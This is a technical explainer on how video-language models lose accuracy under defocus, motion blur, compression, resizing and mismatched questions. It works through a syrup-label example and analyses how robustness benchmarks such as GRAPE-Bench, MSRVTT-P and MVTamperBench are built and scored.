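# Robustness of video-language models to blur, compression, low resolution and mismatched text

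## How does a video-language model read a video, and where can quality be lost?

A video-language model is a machine-learning model that takes video and text together. There are two main types. A retrieval model scores how well a text matches a video, so that people can find clips by describing them. A video LLM is a large language model that receives video frames and a question or instruction, then answers in text. Companies and researchers use these models for video search, traffic monitoring, robotics and live assistants that take video from a phone or smart glasses.

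Everyday video is often poor. Hands shake, lenses focus on the wrong object, weak connections force heavy compression, and software shrinks frames to save computation. The text can also be wrong, for instance when a question contains a false premise about what the video shows. Robustness is how well a model stays accurate under these conditions.

Suppose a person holds a bottle of children's syrup up to a phone camera and asks for the dose, which the label gives as 2.5 ml. *Artic* (Wu, Ren et al., 2026), a study of live video assistants, uses a similar case. The phone lacks the computing power to run a large model, so it compresses the video and sends it to a server. The server decodes the video, selects some frames, resizes them and converts them into the vectors that the model processes.

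Each of these steps can lose information about the label, and a general result limits what the later steps can do about it. If X is the label, Y the decoded video and Z the resized frames computed from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Sharpening a picture may make the surviving detail easier to use, but it adds no new evidence about this particular label. A model can still answer correctly if another frame shows the label clearly, or if general knowledge happens to supply the right guess.

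### Capture: defocus and motion blur

Blur is an averaging of each pixel with its neighbours. If S is the sharp picture and B the blurred one, then

B(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ k(i, j) · S(x − i, y − j).

This operation is a convolution. The kernel k is a small grid of weights that add up to 1, and its shape depends on the cause of the blur.

In defocus, the lens spreads each point of the scene into a small disc, so k is roughly equally wide in every direction. The syrup bottle blurs this way if the camera focuses on the wall behind it, and it stays blurred until the focus changes. Motion blur occurs when the hand or the phone moves during the short exposure in which the sensor collects light. Here k is a streak along the path of movement. A sideways movement smears the vertical strokes of a digit but leaves much of the horizontal strokes intact.

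*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of video models under poor visual conditions, imitates defocus with a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall off smoothly from the centre. It imitates motion blur by combining neighbouring frames under simulated camera shake.

Small marks disappear first. If the digits on the label are 20 pixels high and the decimal point is a dark square 3 pixels across, averaging over a window of 9 × 9 pixels leaves the centre of the point with one ninth of its original contrast, because the point fills only 9 of the window's 81 pixels. The digits may remain legible while the point fades into the label, so "2.5 ml" could be read as "25 ml", ten times the dose.

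Software could largely reverse the averaging if the exact blur kernel were known and the picture had no noise. Real pictures contain noise, and the kernel is usually unknown, so faint detail can be lost permanently. Other frames offer a better chance of recovering it. Motion blur often clears when the hand pauses, but a badly focused camera may produce many equally blurred frames in a row.

### Encoding: keyframes, predicted frames and quantization

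Uncompressed video at 1920 × 1080 pixels, 30 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel needs about 1.5 gigabits a second, but a phone connection may carry a few megabits a second. Video encoders such as H.264 and H.265 shrink the video by using the similarity between frames and discarding detail.

A keyframe holds a complete picture that the decoder can reconstruct without any other frame. A predicted frame holds instructions for copying blocks from other frames, shifted to follow movement, together with the remaining differences. The encoder converts the picture content of a keyframe, or the differences of a predicted frame, into coefficients that describe coarse and fine patterns within each block. It then rounds each coefficient c to a multiple of a step size Δ:

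ĉ = Δ · round(c / Δ).

Quantization rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size, which the quantization parameter (QP) sets. A coefficient of 18 becomes 20 at a step size of 10, but at a step size of 40 it becomes 0 and the pattern it described is lost. In H.264 and H.265, the step size doubles with every increase of 6 in QP. Wu and colleagues let QP range from 20 to 51 within a single picture, which makes the coarsest step about 36 times the finest.

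Bitrate is the number of bits per second of encoded video. At 200 kilobits per second and 30 frames per second, the encoder has on average fewer than 7,000 bits per frame, or about one bit for every 140 pixels of a 1280 × 720 picture. It meets this target mainly by raising the QP. Neighbouring blocks then lose their fine patterns separately, so the picture looks smeared and has visible block edges. Wu and colleagues point out that this does more harm to a page of text, which depends on the fine detail that the encoder removes first, than to a lawn under a blue sky, which is still recognisable without it.

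Low bitrate can also keep the syrup label smeared after the camera has focused. When the camera finds its focus half a second after the bottle enters the picture, the newly sharp lettering differs only slightly from the smeared lettering in the previous frame. If the encoder rounds those differences to zero, the decoder keeps repeating the old block. Holding the bottle still helps, because a static scene needs few bits for movement and leaves more for refining the label.

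### Transmission and decoding

Network conditions can change faster than the encoder adapts. Wu and colleagues took a phone into an elevator while it sent data over a commercial 5G network. The available bandwidth fell from their ceiling of 5 megabits per second to 1.23 within 1.5 seconds. In their prototype, the bitrate took about 1.17 seconds to follow, and frames arrived up to 1,389 milliseconds late.

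If part of the encoded data is lost or damaged, the decoded video can show broken blocks or smears, known as bitstream errors. Predicted frames copy from earlier pictures, so the damage can spread from frame to frame until fresh picture data replaces it, which happens at the next intact keyframe at the latest. He and colleagues reproduce these errors by damaging the encoded data instead of drawing blocks on the picture.

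The phone can resend a lost packet, though this adds delay. The decoder cannot recover the exact coefficients after quantization, because the phone never sent them.

### Frame sampling and resizing

A video LLM usually receives only some of the decoded frames. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) explains that two minutes of video at 24 frames a second would produce more than two million visual tokens (the vectors that represent patches of the picture in the model's input), far more than most language models can take in.

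*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule for choosing frames. Its open video-language model takes two frames a second, up to 384 frames when it answers questions. If the video is too long for that, the model spaces the 384 frames evenly, which for a ten-minute video means about one every 1.6 seconds. Limits vary widely between models. Among those that He and colleagues ran, the limit was 16 frames for one and 768 for others.

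If the person turns the bottle and the dose faces the camera for only 0.4 seconds, sampling at half-second intervals can miss it. The selected frames then show a sharp bottle from the wrong side. Even spacing also takes no account of sharpness, so it may pick a frame with motion blur and skip a clear one beside it. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) stresses that sampling also loses rapid changes that are visible only from frame to frame.

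Next, software resizes the frames. Resolution loss means fewer pixels per object, which can happen because the camera records a small picture, the object is far away or software shrinks the frame. He and colleagues reduced frames to at most 768 pixels on the long side for the commercial models in their test, then saved them as JPEG images, which compressed them a second time. The same reduction would shrink a frame 1920 pixels wide to two fifths of its width and height. The 20-pixel digits on the syrup label would be 8 pixels high, and the decimal point would be 1.2 pixels across. Enlarging the frame again would make the shapes bigger but add no detail.

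Many models limit the total number of pixels for the whole video, called a pixel budget, so using more frames can mean making each frame smaller. Unlike the losses on the phone, losses from sampling and resizing are reversible as long as the server keeps the decoded video, because a system could go back for more frames or crop the label at full size. A model that receives one fixed set of small frames can't recover the lost detail this way.

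### Patches and visual tokens

Most video LLMs combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder divides each frame into square patches and computes a vector for each patch. A frame of height H and width W with patches of side P gives H × W / P² patches, as *ResidualViT for Efficient Temporally Dense Video Encoding* (2025) sets out. The connector then compresses these vectors into fewer visual tokens.

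The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) documents one widely used design. The model resizes each side of the frame to a multiple of 28 pixels, uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, groups two consecutive frames and merges four neighbouring patches into one token. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) works through a case with eight frames of 704 × 1088 pixels:

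- Resizing changes each frame to 700 × 1092 pixels.
- Each pair of frames gives 50 × 78 = 3,900 patches, so the four pairs give 15,600.
- Merging by four leaves 3,900 visual tokens for the whole clip.

So each token covers 28 × 28 pixels in two consecutive frames. On the shrunken syrup label, the figure "2.5" could fall within one token.

It is harder to say whether the decimal point survives this step than whether it survives the earlier ones. The token covers 4,704 colour values and, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, is a vector of 3,584 numbers, so it can hold a good deal of detail. Which details it retains depends on training. In the usual design, the language model has no access to the pixels, so it cannot recover a distinction that the vision encoder has dropped.

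Other models compress differently. Clark and colleagues pool 3 × 3 patches for video and 2 × 2 for still images, so a video frame gets fewer than half as many tokens as a still image of the same size. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) describes a connector that condenses every frame into 64 tokens. The model in *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) encodes each frame as a separate image, with a text timestamp before it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also adds text timestamps, which record when the sampled frames occurred but cannot recover what happened between them.

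### From tokens to an answer or a ranking

A video LLM places the visual tokens and the question in one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for each new token from the video, the question and the answer so far. The language prior, meaning what the model would predict from text alone, always influences these probabilities, and more strongly when the visual evidence is weak.

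This tendency can help the model answer correctly. Wu and colleagues give the example of a football match in which the jersey's colour and number identify a player whose face is unrecognisable. For the syrup, the same tendency is dangerous. If 5 ml is a common dose in the training text, the model may answer "5 ml" when the label is unreadable. Apart from the number, this wrong answer may read exactly like a correct one. An earlier clear frame of the label, if it is still in the model's input or memory, is a much more reliable basis for an answer because it contains evidence about this bottle.

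A retrieval model produces a score instead of a sentence. In the common two-encoder design that Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, describe, one encoder turns the video into a vector and another does the same for the text. Newer systems often use a single model for both. *VeRVE* (2026), for example, adapts a model built for generating text. As *TraVEL* (2026) explains for current models, the system computes one vector v for each video in advance and compares it with the vector q of the search text by cosine similarity:

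s(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖).

It then lists the videos from the highest score to the lowest. The order becomes wrong if blur or compression shifts the syrup clip's vector and another clip moves ahead of it. A search for "person showing a bottle to the camera" may still succeed when the label is illegible, but a search for "label with a dose of 2.5 ml" depends on the lost detail. Some systems re-score the best candidates with a slower model. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) re-scored the top 100 in its tests. The slower model can correct the order of the candidates it receives, but it cannot bring back a clip that the first search left out.

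### Text that does not fit the video

A mismatched pair is a video and a text that doesn't match it, either entirely or in one detail. If the video is the syrup clip, "A man repairs a bicycle" is entirely wrong, while "The label gives a dose of 25 ml" is wrong only in the number. Spelling mistakes are different because a misspelt description can keep its meaning and should still lead to the right video.

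Retrieval models are trained to raise the similarity of matching video-text pairs and lower that of non-matching ones, as in *HVD* (2026). But if the non-matching texts describe quite different scenes, the model can tell them apart by objects and setting alone. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) therefore adds hard negatives, which are texts that are nearly right but differ in, for example, the order of events or a negation. A model that misses such differences gives the wrong text a high score.

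With a video LLM, the mismatched text is often the user's question. For example, the label in a video reads 2.5 ml per dose, but the user asks, "The label says 25 ml, so how many doses are in a 100 ml bottle?" A good answer corrects the figure to 2.5 ml and gives 40 doses. A model that accepts the premise divides correctly but answers four. This error can occur even when the video is sharp, so better cameras and higher bitrates would not prevent it.

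Poor video and mismatched text can also combine. If the label is unreadable in every frame, "What is the dose?" becomes an unanswerable question, meaning that the video does not contain the answer, even though the person holding the bottle can easily read it. Delay has a similar effect. If someone swaps bottles and asks "And this one?", the model may give the dose for the first bottle because the frames showing the second have not arrived yet.

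## How are robustness tests built, and what do their scores mean?

A robustness test degrades a good video in a controlled way and gives a model the same task on both versions. Any drop in the model's score on the degraded version measures the effect of the degradation. The degradation is called a corruption, or perturbation, and its strength is called its severity. ImageNet-C, a 2019 test for image classifiers, established the method, and researchers have since extended it to video.

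### MSRVTT-P and YouCook2-P

Schiappa and colleagues built the first large robustness test for video-language models in 2022, using the task of text-to-video retrieval. They altered two existing collections to make the test sets MSRVTT-P and YouCook2-P. MSRVTT contains clips of everyday activities, about 10 seconds each, and YouCook2 contains long cooking videos divided into captioned clips. They applied 18 kinds of noise, blur, camera movement, compression and altered timing, each at five severities, for a total of 90 visual perturbations. They also made 35 text perturbations, such as spelling mistakes, swapped words, changes of gender and missing nouns or verbs.

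The five retrieval models tested were MIL-NCE, VideoCLIP, UniVL, COOT and FIT. Their score was R@K, the percentage of searches that return the right video among the first K results.

Perturbing the video usually did more harm than perturbing the text. On MSRVTT-P, a version of VideoCLIP not trained on that collection kept on average 66% of its clean score when the video was perturbed and 86% when the text was. FIT kept almost the same share in both cases (91% and 92%), while COOT lost more from perturbed text on YouCook2-P (52% kept for video and 44% for text). The comparison also depends on which perturbations are averaged, because no common scale equates a misspelt word with a given amount of noise. These text averages exclude perturbations that drop or reorder words, and VideoCLIP kept only 39% when words were dropped from the captions.

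The models differed most under noise, where VideoCLIP kept 22% of its clean score and FIT kept 81%. Schiappa and colleagues suggest this may be because FIT uses a vision transformer, while the others rely on an older type of network. But FIT also learned from different data, including still images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Models pre-trained on a large general collection were typically more robust than those trained only on the target collection. Damaging both the video and the text could also do more harm than damaging only one. FIT lost nothing when the testers appended an irrelevant phrase to the text and 2% when they compressed the frames as JPEG images, but it lost 11% when they did both.

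Newer models have superseded all five. The largest had 181 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of current video LLMs, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval*, tested newer retrieval models with twelve perturbations at five severities and still found sharp drops. They also found that when the query is a corrupted video, a few items in the collection become "hubs" that appear among the top 15 results for a disproportionate number of queries. Different corrupted queries therefore tend to return the same few wrong results.

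### Three ways to corrupt a video

The simplest method corrupts each frame of a video separately. Schiappa and colleagues added noise, blur and camera movement this way, which let them reuse tools made for still images. This works well for defocus with a fixed kernel, since every frame should receive the same blur. Random corruptions are less convincing because they change with every frame. A model that combines several frames can average out flickering noise, but not a smear that stays on the lens.

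Other tests make the corruption coherent over time. Zhang and colleagues keep one noise pattern for the whole video and use the movement between frames to blur fast-moving regions more than slow ones. In GRAPE-Bench, He and colleagues fix water droplets in place on the simulated lens and move raindrops along continuous paths. But coherent corruption is not always realistic. Much of the noise from a real sensor changes from frame to frame, so a fixed noise pattern looks more like dirt on the lens than like the noise in low-light footage.

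The third method corrupts the encoded data. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, used it on video classifiers, which assign one label to each clip. They compressed clips with H.265, flipped bits and dropped packets, so the damage could spread to later frames. They used two compression modes. One targets a fixed average bitrate, so a busy scene loses more detail than a static one. The other controls the quantization parameter, so the loss of detail is more even across clips but the bitrate varies. Two compression tests can therefore remove very different amounts of detail from the same clip.

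To test bitstream errors, He and colleagues decode the damaged file and re-encode the result as a valid video, so every model receives the same broken blocks. The test covers this visible damage but not what a live decoder might do instead, such as freeze the picture or skip frames.

### The synthetic set of GRAPE-Bench

GRAPE-Bench tests video LLMs with multiple-choice questions. Its synthetic set contains 10,841 question groups. Each group has a clean video, one corrupted copy and three questions, for a total of 32,523 questions. Of the groups, 3,000 use driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog. The other 7,841 use mostly daily-life videos with one of eight corruptions: a wet lens, an obscuring pane of glass, overexposure, underexposure, defocus, motion blur, low bitrate or bitstream errors.

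Each of the three questions belongs to a different level. A level 1 question is about a coarse object or event, a level 2 question is about a particular property, action or relation, and a level 3 question requires the model to combine several observations. For the syrup clip, they might be "What is the person holding?", "Which way does the person turn the bottle?" and "How many times does the label face the camera before the person puts the bottle down?"

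The model answers each question twice, once with the clean video and once with the corrupted copy. The wording, the options and the correct answer stay the same. This pairing is the main strength of the design, because differences in question difficulty cannot explain the accuracy loss.

An automatic pipeline writes the questions and puts them through six checks. These include comparing the stated answer with frames from the video, looking for near-duplicate questions and testing whether the wrong options are plausible. To check that a question needs the video, the pipeline has a model attempt it without the video or the options. If a question fails, the pipeline rewrites the options or the whole group. The quality of the set depends almost entirely on these automatic checks, because 10,818 groups passed automatically and He and colleagues reviewed and corrected only the remaining 23 by hand.

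The check for video necessity is useful but weaker than a no-video control, in which the model answers every question with the options but without the video. For example, the question "What dose does the label give?" doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but common sense is enough to pick 2.5 ml if the other options are 250 ml, 1 litre and 2 litres. The separate check on wrong options should catch such cases, though only a no-video control would measure how many remain.

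The scoring also favours guessing. Models are asked to reply with only the letter of an option, and a reply without a recognisable letter counts as wrong. A model that says the picture is too blurred to tell therefore gets no credit, while one that picks a letter at random is sometimes right. GRAPE-Bench measures how often a model picks the correct option, not whether its confidence is justified or how it reached the answer. PVRBench, a related test, also examines the reasoning.

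### Absolute and relative robustness

Let A_clean be the accuracy on clean video and A_deg the accuracy on degraded video, both in per cent. The accuracy loss is A_clean − A_deg, in percentage points. Schiappa and colleagues turn it into two scores. Absolute robustness is

γₐ = 1 − (A_clean − A_deg) / 100,

and relative robustness is

γᵣ = 1 − (A_clean − A_deg) / A_clean = A_deg / A_clean.

A value of 1 means no change. The defocus results of GRAPE-Bench make a convenient example. Averaged over 23 open models, accuracy on the same 2,943 questions was 81.6% with clean video and 67.5% with defocused video. This gives:

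- accuracy loss = 81.6 − 67.5 = 14.1 points
- γₐ = 1 − 14.1/100 = 0.859
- γᵣ = 67.5/81.6 = 0.827

The two scores can lead to different conclusions. On MSRVTT-P, UniVL's absolute robustness fell from 0.94 to 0.82 after training on that collection, but its relative robustness fell only from 0.67 to 0.65. Its clean score, inferred from these figures, rose from about 18% to about 51%, so the trained model lost more correct results under corruption but a similar share of its total. Clean accuracy also varies with input length, frame rate and sampling method, so accuracy under corruption alone does not compare models fairly. Yi and colleagues therefore report relative robustness too, under another name.

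Relative robustness has its own weakness in multiple-choice tests, because a model that sees nothing still gets some answers right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate g. Its accuracy, written as a fraction, is then

A = k + (1 − k) · g, so k = (A − g) / (1 − g).

Dividing k for degraded video by k for clean video gives a corrected ratio:

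γ_corrected = (A_deg − g) / (A_clean − g).

He and colleagues read each answer as a letter from A to D. If every question has four options, g is 25%, and the defocus result becomes (67.5 − 25) / (81.6 − 25) = 0.75. On this estimate, the models answered about 75% of the questions correctly without guessing when the video was clean and 57% when it was defocused. That is a drop of about a quarter, whereas the uncorrected ratio suggests a drop of about a sixth.

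This correction assumes that guesses are random, but in practice a model's language prior often helps it guess better than chance. If accuracy in a no-video control were 40%, for instance, the corrected ratio would fall to 0.66. The defocus result is therefore compatible with quite different amounts of lost visual information, depending on the no-video accuracy, which cannot be derived from the clean and degraded scores.

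Accuracy loss is also a net figure, because some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, partly by luck. A loss of 14.1 points could mean that 14.1% of answers became wrong and none improved, or that 20% became wrong and 5.9% became right. These cases can be distinguished by counting degradation-sensitive questions, which a model answers correctly from the good video and wrongly from the degraded one. DeViBench, a test for low-bitrate video, focuses on these questions, so its scores should fall more than those of a general test.

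Relative robustness, the ratio of noisy to clean accuracy, becomes unstable when clean accuracy is very low. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tests models by adding spelling errors, grammatical errors and stray symbols to the text. With this noise, Video-ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 1.1% to 2.5%, a ratio of about 2.3, while LiveCC's rose from 68.4% to 70.9%, a ratio of 1.04. Judged by the ratio alone, Video-ChatGPT would be much more robust than LiveCC, although it got nearly everything wrong in both conditions.

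### Severity, source videos and room to fall

GRAPE-Bench applies each corruption at one fixed strength, so it can measure the effect of one level of defocus, for example, but not how quickly accuracy declines as defocus gets worse. Measuring that decline would take a dose-response curve, which plots accuracy against severity for the same videos and questions. He et al. name this as a limitation and plan to release code for producing other strengths.

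Results on single images show why the curve matters. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the five most harmful corruptions for each model at low, middle and high severity, using a set of difficult image questions. For Gemma3-12B at low severity, the worst was glass blur, which distorts an image as if through textured glass. It lowered the score by 8.9 points, and zoom blur was not among the worst five. At high severity, zoom blur lowered the score by 9.9 points and glass blur was no longer among the worst five. A researcher who tested only one of these levels would draw the wrong conclusion about which corruptions are most harmful at the other. Glass blur even lowered the score less at middle severity (4.6 points) than at low. Either chance moves these figures by several points or the severity settings do not match what is difficult for the model.

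The choice of source videos also limits comparisons between corruptions. In GRAPE-Bench, each question group receives only one corruption, so rain and defocus fall on different videos with different questions. Accuracy on the clean videos varies between these subsets, from 70.9% for those that later received snow to 82.1% for those that received a wet lens. The obscuring glass lowered accuracy by 20.1 points on average, and bitstream errors lowered it by 4.4. Glass was the worst corruption for all 23 models, so the result does not depend on one weak model. It could still depend on the videos or on the chosen strengths, since a higher rate of bitstream errors would do more damage. Small gaps are even less reliable. Snow lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and rain by 8.9, but with 2,250 questions in each subset, chance alone can shift one model's loss by roughly a point. Averaging over many models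 removes only part of this uncertainty because they all answer the same questions.

Comparisons between models on the same corruption are more reliable, because all the models are tested on the same clips. Even then, a model with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose. The table shows four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, across all twelve corruptions. The clean scores are calculated from the corrupted scores and losses that He and colleagues report, and the last column assumes four options per question.

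| Qwen3.5 size (parameters) | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Loss (points) | Relative robustness | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 66.4% | 56.0% | 10.4 | 0.843 | 0.749 |
| 2 billion | 75.1% | 63.8% | 11.3 | 0.850 | 0.774 |
| 9 billion | 84.0% | 74.6% | 9.4 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| 27 billion | 88.2% | 80.3% | 7.9 | 0.910 | 0.875 |

The smallest model appears more robust than the next size up when measured by accuracy loss, but less robust by either ratio. The gap between the smallest and largest models is wider under the corrected ratio than under the plain one. Accuracy on corrupted inputs may matter most to someone choosing a model, and here it rises with every step in size.

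The same problem affects comparisons between question levels. Under the obscuring glass, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on level 1 questions and by 14.0 points on level 3 questions. He and colleagues warn that level 3 had lower clean accuracy and so less room to fall. The difference therefore does not by itself show that basic perception is more fragile than complex reasoning.

Models can also seem robust when visual information fails to reach their written answers. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested single-image models through both their answers and probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal features. The effects of corruption did not carry over to the answers. Much of the visual information had failed to reach them even with clean images, so corruption had little left to remove.

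Questions that need little detail can also hide errors on those that need more. Suppose a test has 80 questions like "What is the person holding?" and 20 like "What dose does the label give?", and a model answers all of them correctly from clean video. If blur doesn't affect its answers to the first kind but makes it get half of the second kind wrong, accuracy falls by only 10 points, although the model can now read only half of the labels. Schiappa and colleagues' temporal tests show a similar effect in practice. Shuffling frames within short segments barely affected retrieval, because objects and settings were enough to identify most clips. The task hardly required the order of events, so the high score doesn't show how well the models would cope when order matters.

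How much blur affects a question depends on the size of the detail needed to answer it. Questions that need only simple reasoning can still be sensitive to corruption, and in GRAPE-Bench these level 1 questions lost the most points under 11 of the 12 corruptions. "Is there a pedestrian at the crossing?" takes almost no reasoning, but the answer may depend on a few dozen pixels.

### Quality loss and tampering

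Some robustness tests measure a different ability. In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate edits, such as those someone might make to hide an event in surveillance footage or get banned material past a platform's filters. They made five edited versions of each of 3,487 videos, for a total of 17,435 clips. Each version alters one second in the middle of the video by removing it, covering it with a black rectangle, turning it upside down, repeating it or replacing it with part of another video.

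The model then has to answer yes or no to whether the video shows signs of tampering. GRAPE-Bench's questions are about the content of the scene, and the damage is an obstacle to answering them, whereas in MVTamperBench the model has to detect the damage itself. A model that missed an upside-down second but described the rest of the video perfectly would do well by GRAPE-Bench's standard and badly by MVTamperBench's.

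Such a test depends closely on frame sampling, so the length of the edit matters. In pilot runs, edits shorter than a second could fall between the frames that some models sample, and edits longer than three seconds often looked like ordinary scene changes. Quality loss usually affects many or all frames, so sampling rarely misses it.

Agarwal and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines missed edits and false alarms:

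F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of edited videos that the model correctly flags, FP the number of intact videos that it wrongly flags and FN the number of edited videos that it misses. Across 45 models, several scored below 0.2 and others above 0.8, with almost no correlation between model size and score (r = 0.05).

Because the test contains equal numbers of edited and intact videos, a model that always answers "yes" would reach an F1 of 0.67, and one that always answers "no" would get 0. A quarter of the models scored about 0.07 or less. With no false alarms, a score of 0.07 means that the model flagged fewer than 4% of the edited videos, so these models answered "no" to nearly all of them. Their low scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than an inability to see the edit.

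The question lists "corruption" among the signs of tampering, so a model could reasonably answer "yes" when a poor connection has left broken blocks in a video that nobody edited. A system that checks footage for manipulation would have to distinguish transmission damage from tampering. MVTamperBench does not test whether models can do this, because its intact videos have no added transmission damage.

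## How much does blur lower accuracy?

In GRAPE-Bench, defocus lowered the average accuracy of video LLMs by 14.1 percentage points, from 81.6% to 67.5%, and motion blur lowered it by 7.1 points, from 80.6% to 73.5%. He and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on about 2,940 questions for each kind of blur.

Defocus lowered accuracy by 10.8 to 19.4 points, and motion blur lowered it by 4.5 to 9.9. Each model lost at least 4 points more from defocus than from motion blur, a gap too large and consistent to be due to chance. Defocus was the second most harmful of the twelve corruptions for every model except GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which lost more from underexposed video.

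| Average loss (points) | All questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 14.1 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Motion blur | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

Defocus blur lowered accuracy most on the simplest questions (level 1), while motion blur lowered it about equally at levels 1 and 2. Losses were smaller at level 3, which may again be partly because accuracy on clean video was already lower there.

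### Small and large models

The table shows how these losses change with model size in the Qwen3.5 family. It gives accuracy on the same questions before and after blurring. The clean scores are again calculated from the reported losses.

| Qwen3.5 size (parameters) | Defocus: clean → blurred | Loss (points) | Motion blur: clean → blurred | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 69.2% → 54.3% | 14.9 | 67.6% → 59.4% | 8.2 |
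| 2 billion | 76.7% → 60.1% | 16.6 | 76.2% → 68.9% | 7.3 |
| 4 billion | 84.2% → 69.6% | 14.6 | 83.7% → 77.3% | 6.4 |
| 9 billion | 87.1% → 72.7% | 14.4 | 85.5% → 80.1% | 5.4 |
| 27 billion | 90.8% → 80.0% | 10.8 | 88.9% → 84.4% | 4.5 |

The accuracy loss from motion blur shrinks with each increase in model size, but the loss from defocus stays between 14 and 17 points up to 9 billion parameters and drops clearly only above that. The largest model still gives more than twice as many wrong answers on defocused video as on sharp video (20.0% versus 9.2%). Although it has nearly seven times as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter model, it is less accurate on defocused video than the smaller model is on sharp video.

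The pattern is less regular in other model families. In InternVL3.5, the accuracy loss from defocus fell from 16.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 13.6 at 38 billion, but the loss from motion blur was about the same at 4 and 38 billion (7.7 and 7.8) and highest at 14 billion (9.9). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, lost slightly more from both kinds of blur than Qwen3.5 with 27 billion. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly on blurred video, but size alone does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

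### Why might defocus cost more?

He and colleagues imitated defocus with a Gaussian filter, and motion blur by combining neighbouring frames under simulated camera shake. Their motion blur is roughly

B_t(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · S_{t+k}(x − aₖ, y − bₖ),

where S_{t+k} is the sharp frame k steps away from frame t, (aₖ, bₖ) is the shift that the simulated shake gives it, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Moving objects leave trails, while still objects smear only as far as the camera shakes.

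Motion blur varies over time, so a model may need only one clear frame to answer a question. Constant defocus removes the same fine detail from every frame, so extra frames are much less useful.

If this explains the gap, receiving more frames should help models more with motion blur than with defocus. The published results allow a rough check. The twelve Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 models sampled two frames a second, up to 768 frames, and lost an average of 5.9 points from motion blur and 13.6 from defocus. The other eleven models, all but one of which received at most 64 frames, lost an average of 8.4 and 14.8 points. The difference between the groups is larger for motion blur (2.5 points) than for defocus (1.2), which fits the explanation.

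This is weak evidence, because the groups also differ in architecture, training and frame size. For clips shorter than 16 seconds, sampling two frames a second gives a model fewer than the 32 frames that several of the other models received. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, the eleventh model, also samples two frames a second from clips of up to five minutes, yet it lost 7.7 points from motion blur.

GRAPE-Bench tests only one setting for each kind of blur, and its defocus setting may be stronger than its motion blur setting. A narrower Gaussian filter or a stronger shake could shrink or reverse the gap. No experiment covered here isolates the cause. To do that, an experiment would need to apply both kinds of blur to the same clips and questions, at strengths that make the picture equally hard for people to read, and then test a version in which only some frames are out of focus.

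Single images allow a partial comparison of motion blur and defocus because they remove the effect of time. *VLM-RobustBench* tests both kinds of blur on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level image questions. For InternVL3.5-8B, motion blur was among the five most harmful distortions at low and middle severity (3.7 and 4.6 points), and defocus was not. For Gemma-3-12B, defocus was among the worst five at low severity (3.4 points), but at middle severity motion blur replaced it (4.6 points). These differences amount to only a few answers out of 532, but they give no sign that defocus is always worse on single images.

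"Defocus" also refers to different operations in the two tests. GRAPE-Bench applies a Gaussian filter to the whole frame, whereas Zhang and colleagues' retrieval test applies a disc-shaped blur mainly to moving regions. A bottle held still would stay mostly sharp in the retrieval test, so losses from the two tests are not directly comparable.

### Which details does blur remove?

The effect of a Gaussian filter depends on how wide the blur is compared with the detail. Consider a pattern of evenly spaced stripes. If σ is the spread of the filter and p is the distance from one stripe to the next, both in pixels, then the filter multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

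exp(−2π²σ² / p²).

| Distance between stripes | Contrast left at σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | almost none |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 80 pixels | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

Digits 20 pixels high have strokes and gaps about 4 pixels wide, so the 8-pixel row applies to them. At σ = 2 the digits are faint but perhaps readable, and at σ = 4 they are nearly gone. The outline of the bottle and the hand holding it are much larger and hardly change.

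Because σ is squared in the exponent, fine detail disappears abruptly as blur increases. Accuracy on questions about small print may hold steady under mild blur and then drop sharply. Accuracy on a test that mixes many kinds of questions would decline more smoothly, because blur removes the detail needed for some questions before others.

However, the losses in GRAPE-Bench extend well beyond reading text. Its defocused clips come mostly from everyday video datasets, including NExT-QA and STAR, which emphasise actions, their order and their causes. A loss of 14 points on these clips suggests that the blur also hid small objects, hand movements or distant people. He and colleagues split their blur results by reasoning level, not by the size of the relevant detail, so they do not show how much more blur harms reading than recognising actions.

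The image results do not settle this either. Across all its distortions, *VLM-RobustBench* measured the largest average losses on questions about image style and on comparisons of attributes (5.3 points each), slightly above the loss on structured images that contain text (4.8 points). But these averages include changes of colour and shape, which could affect style questions for reasons unrelated to blur.

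### Blur on single images

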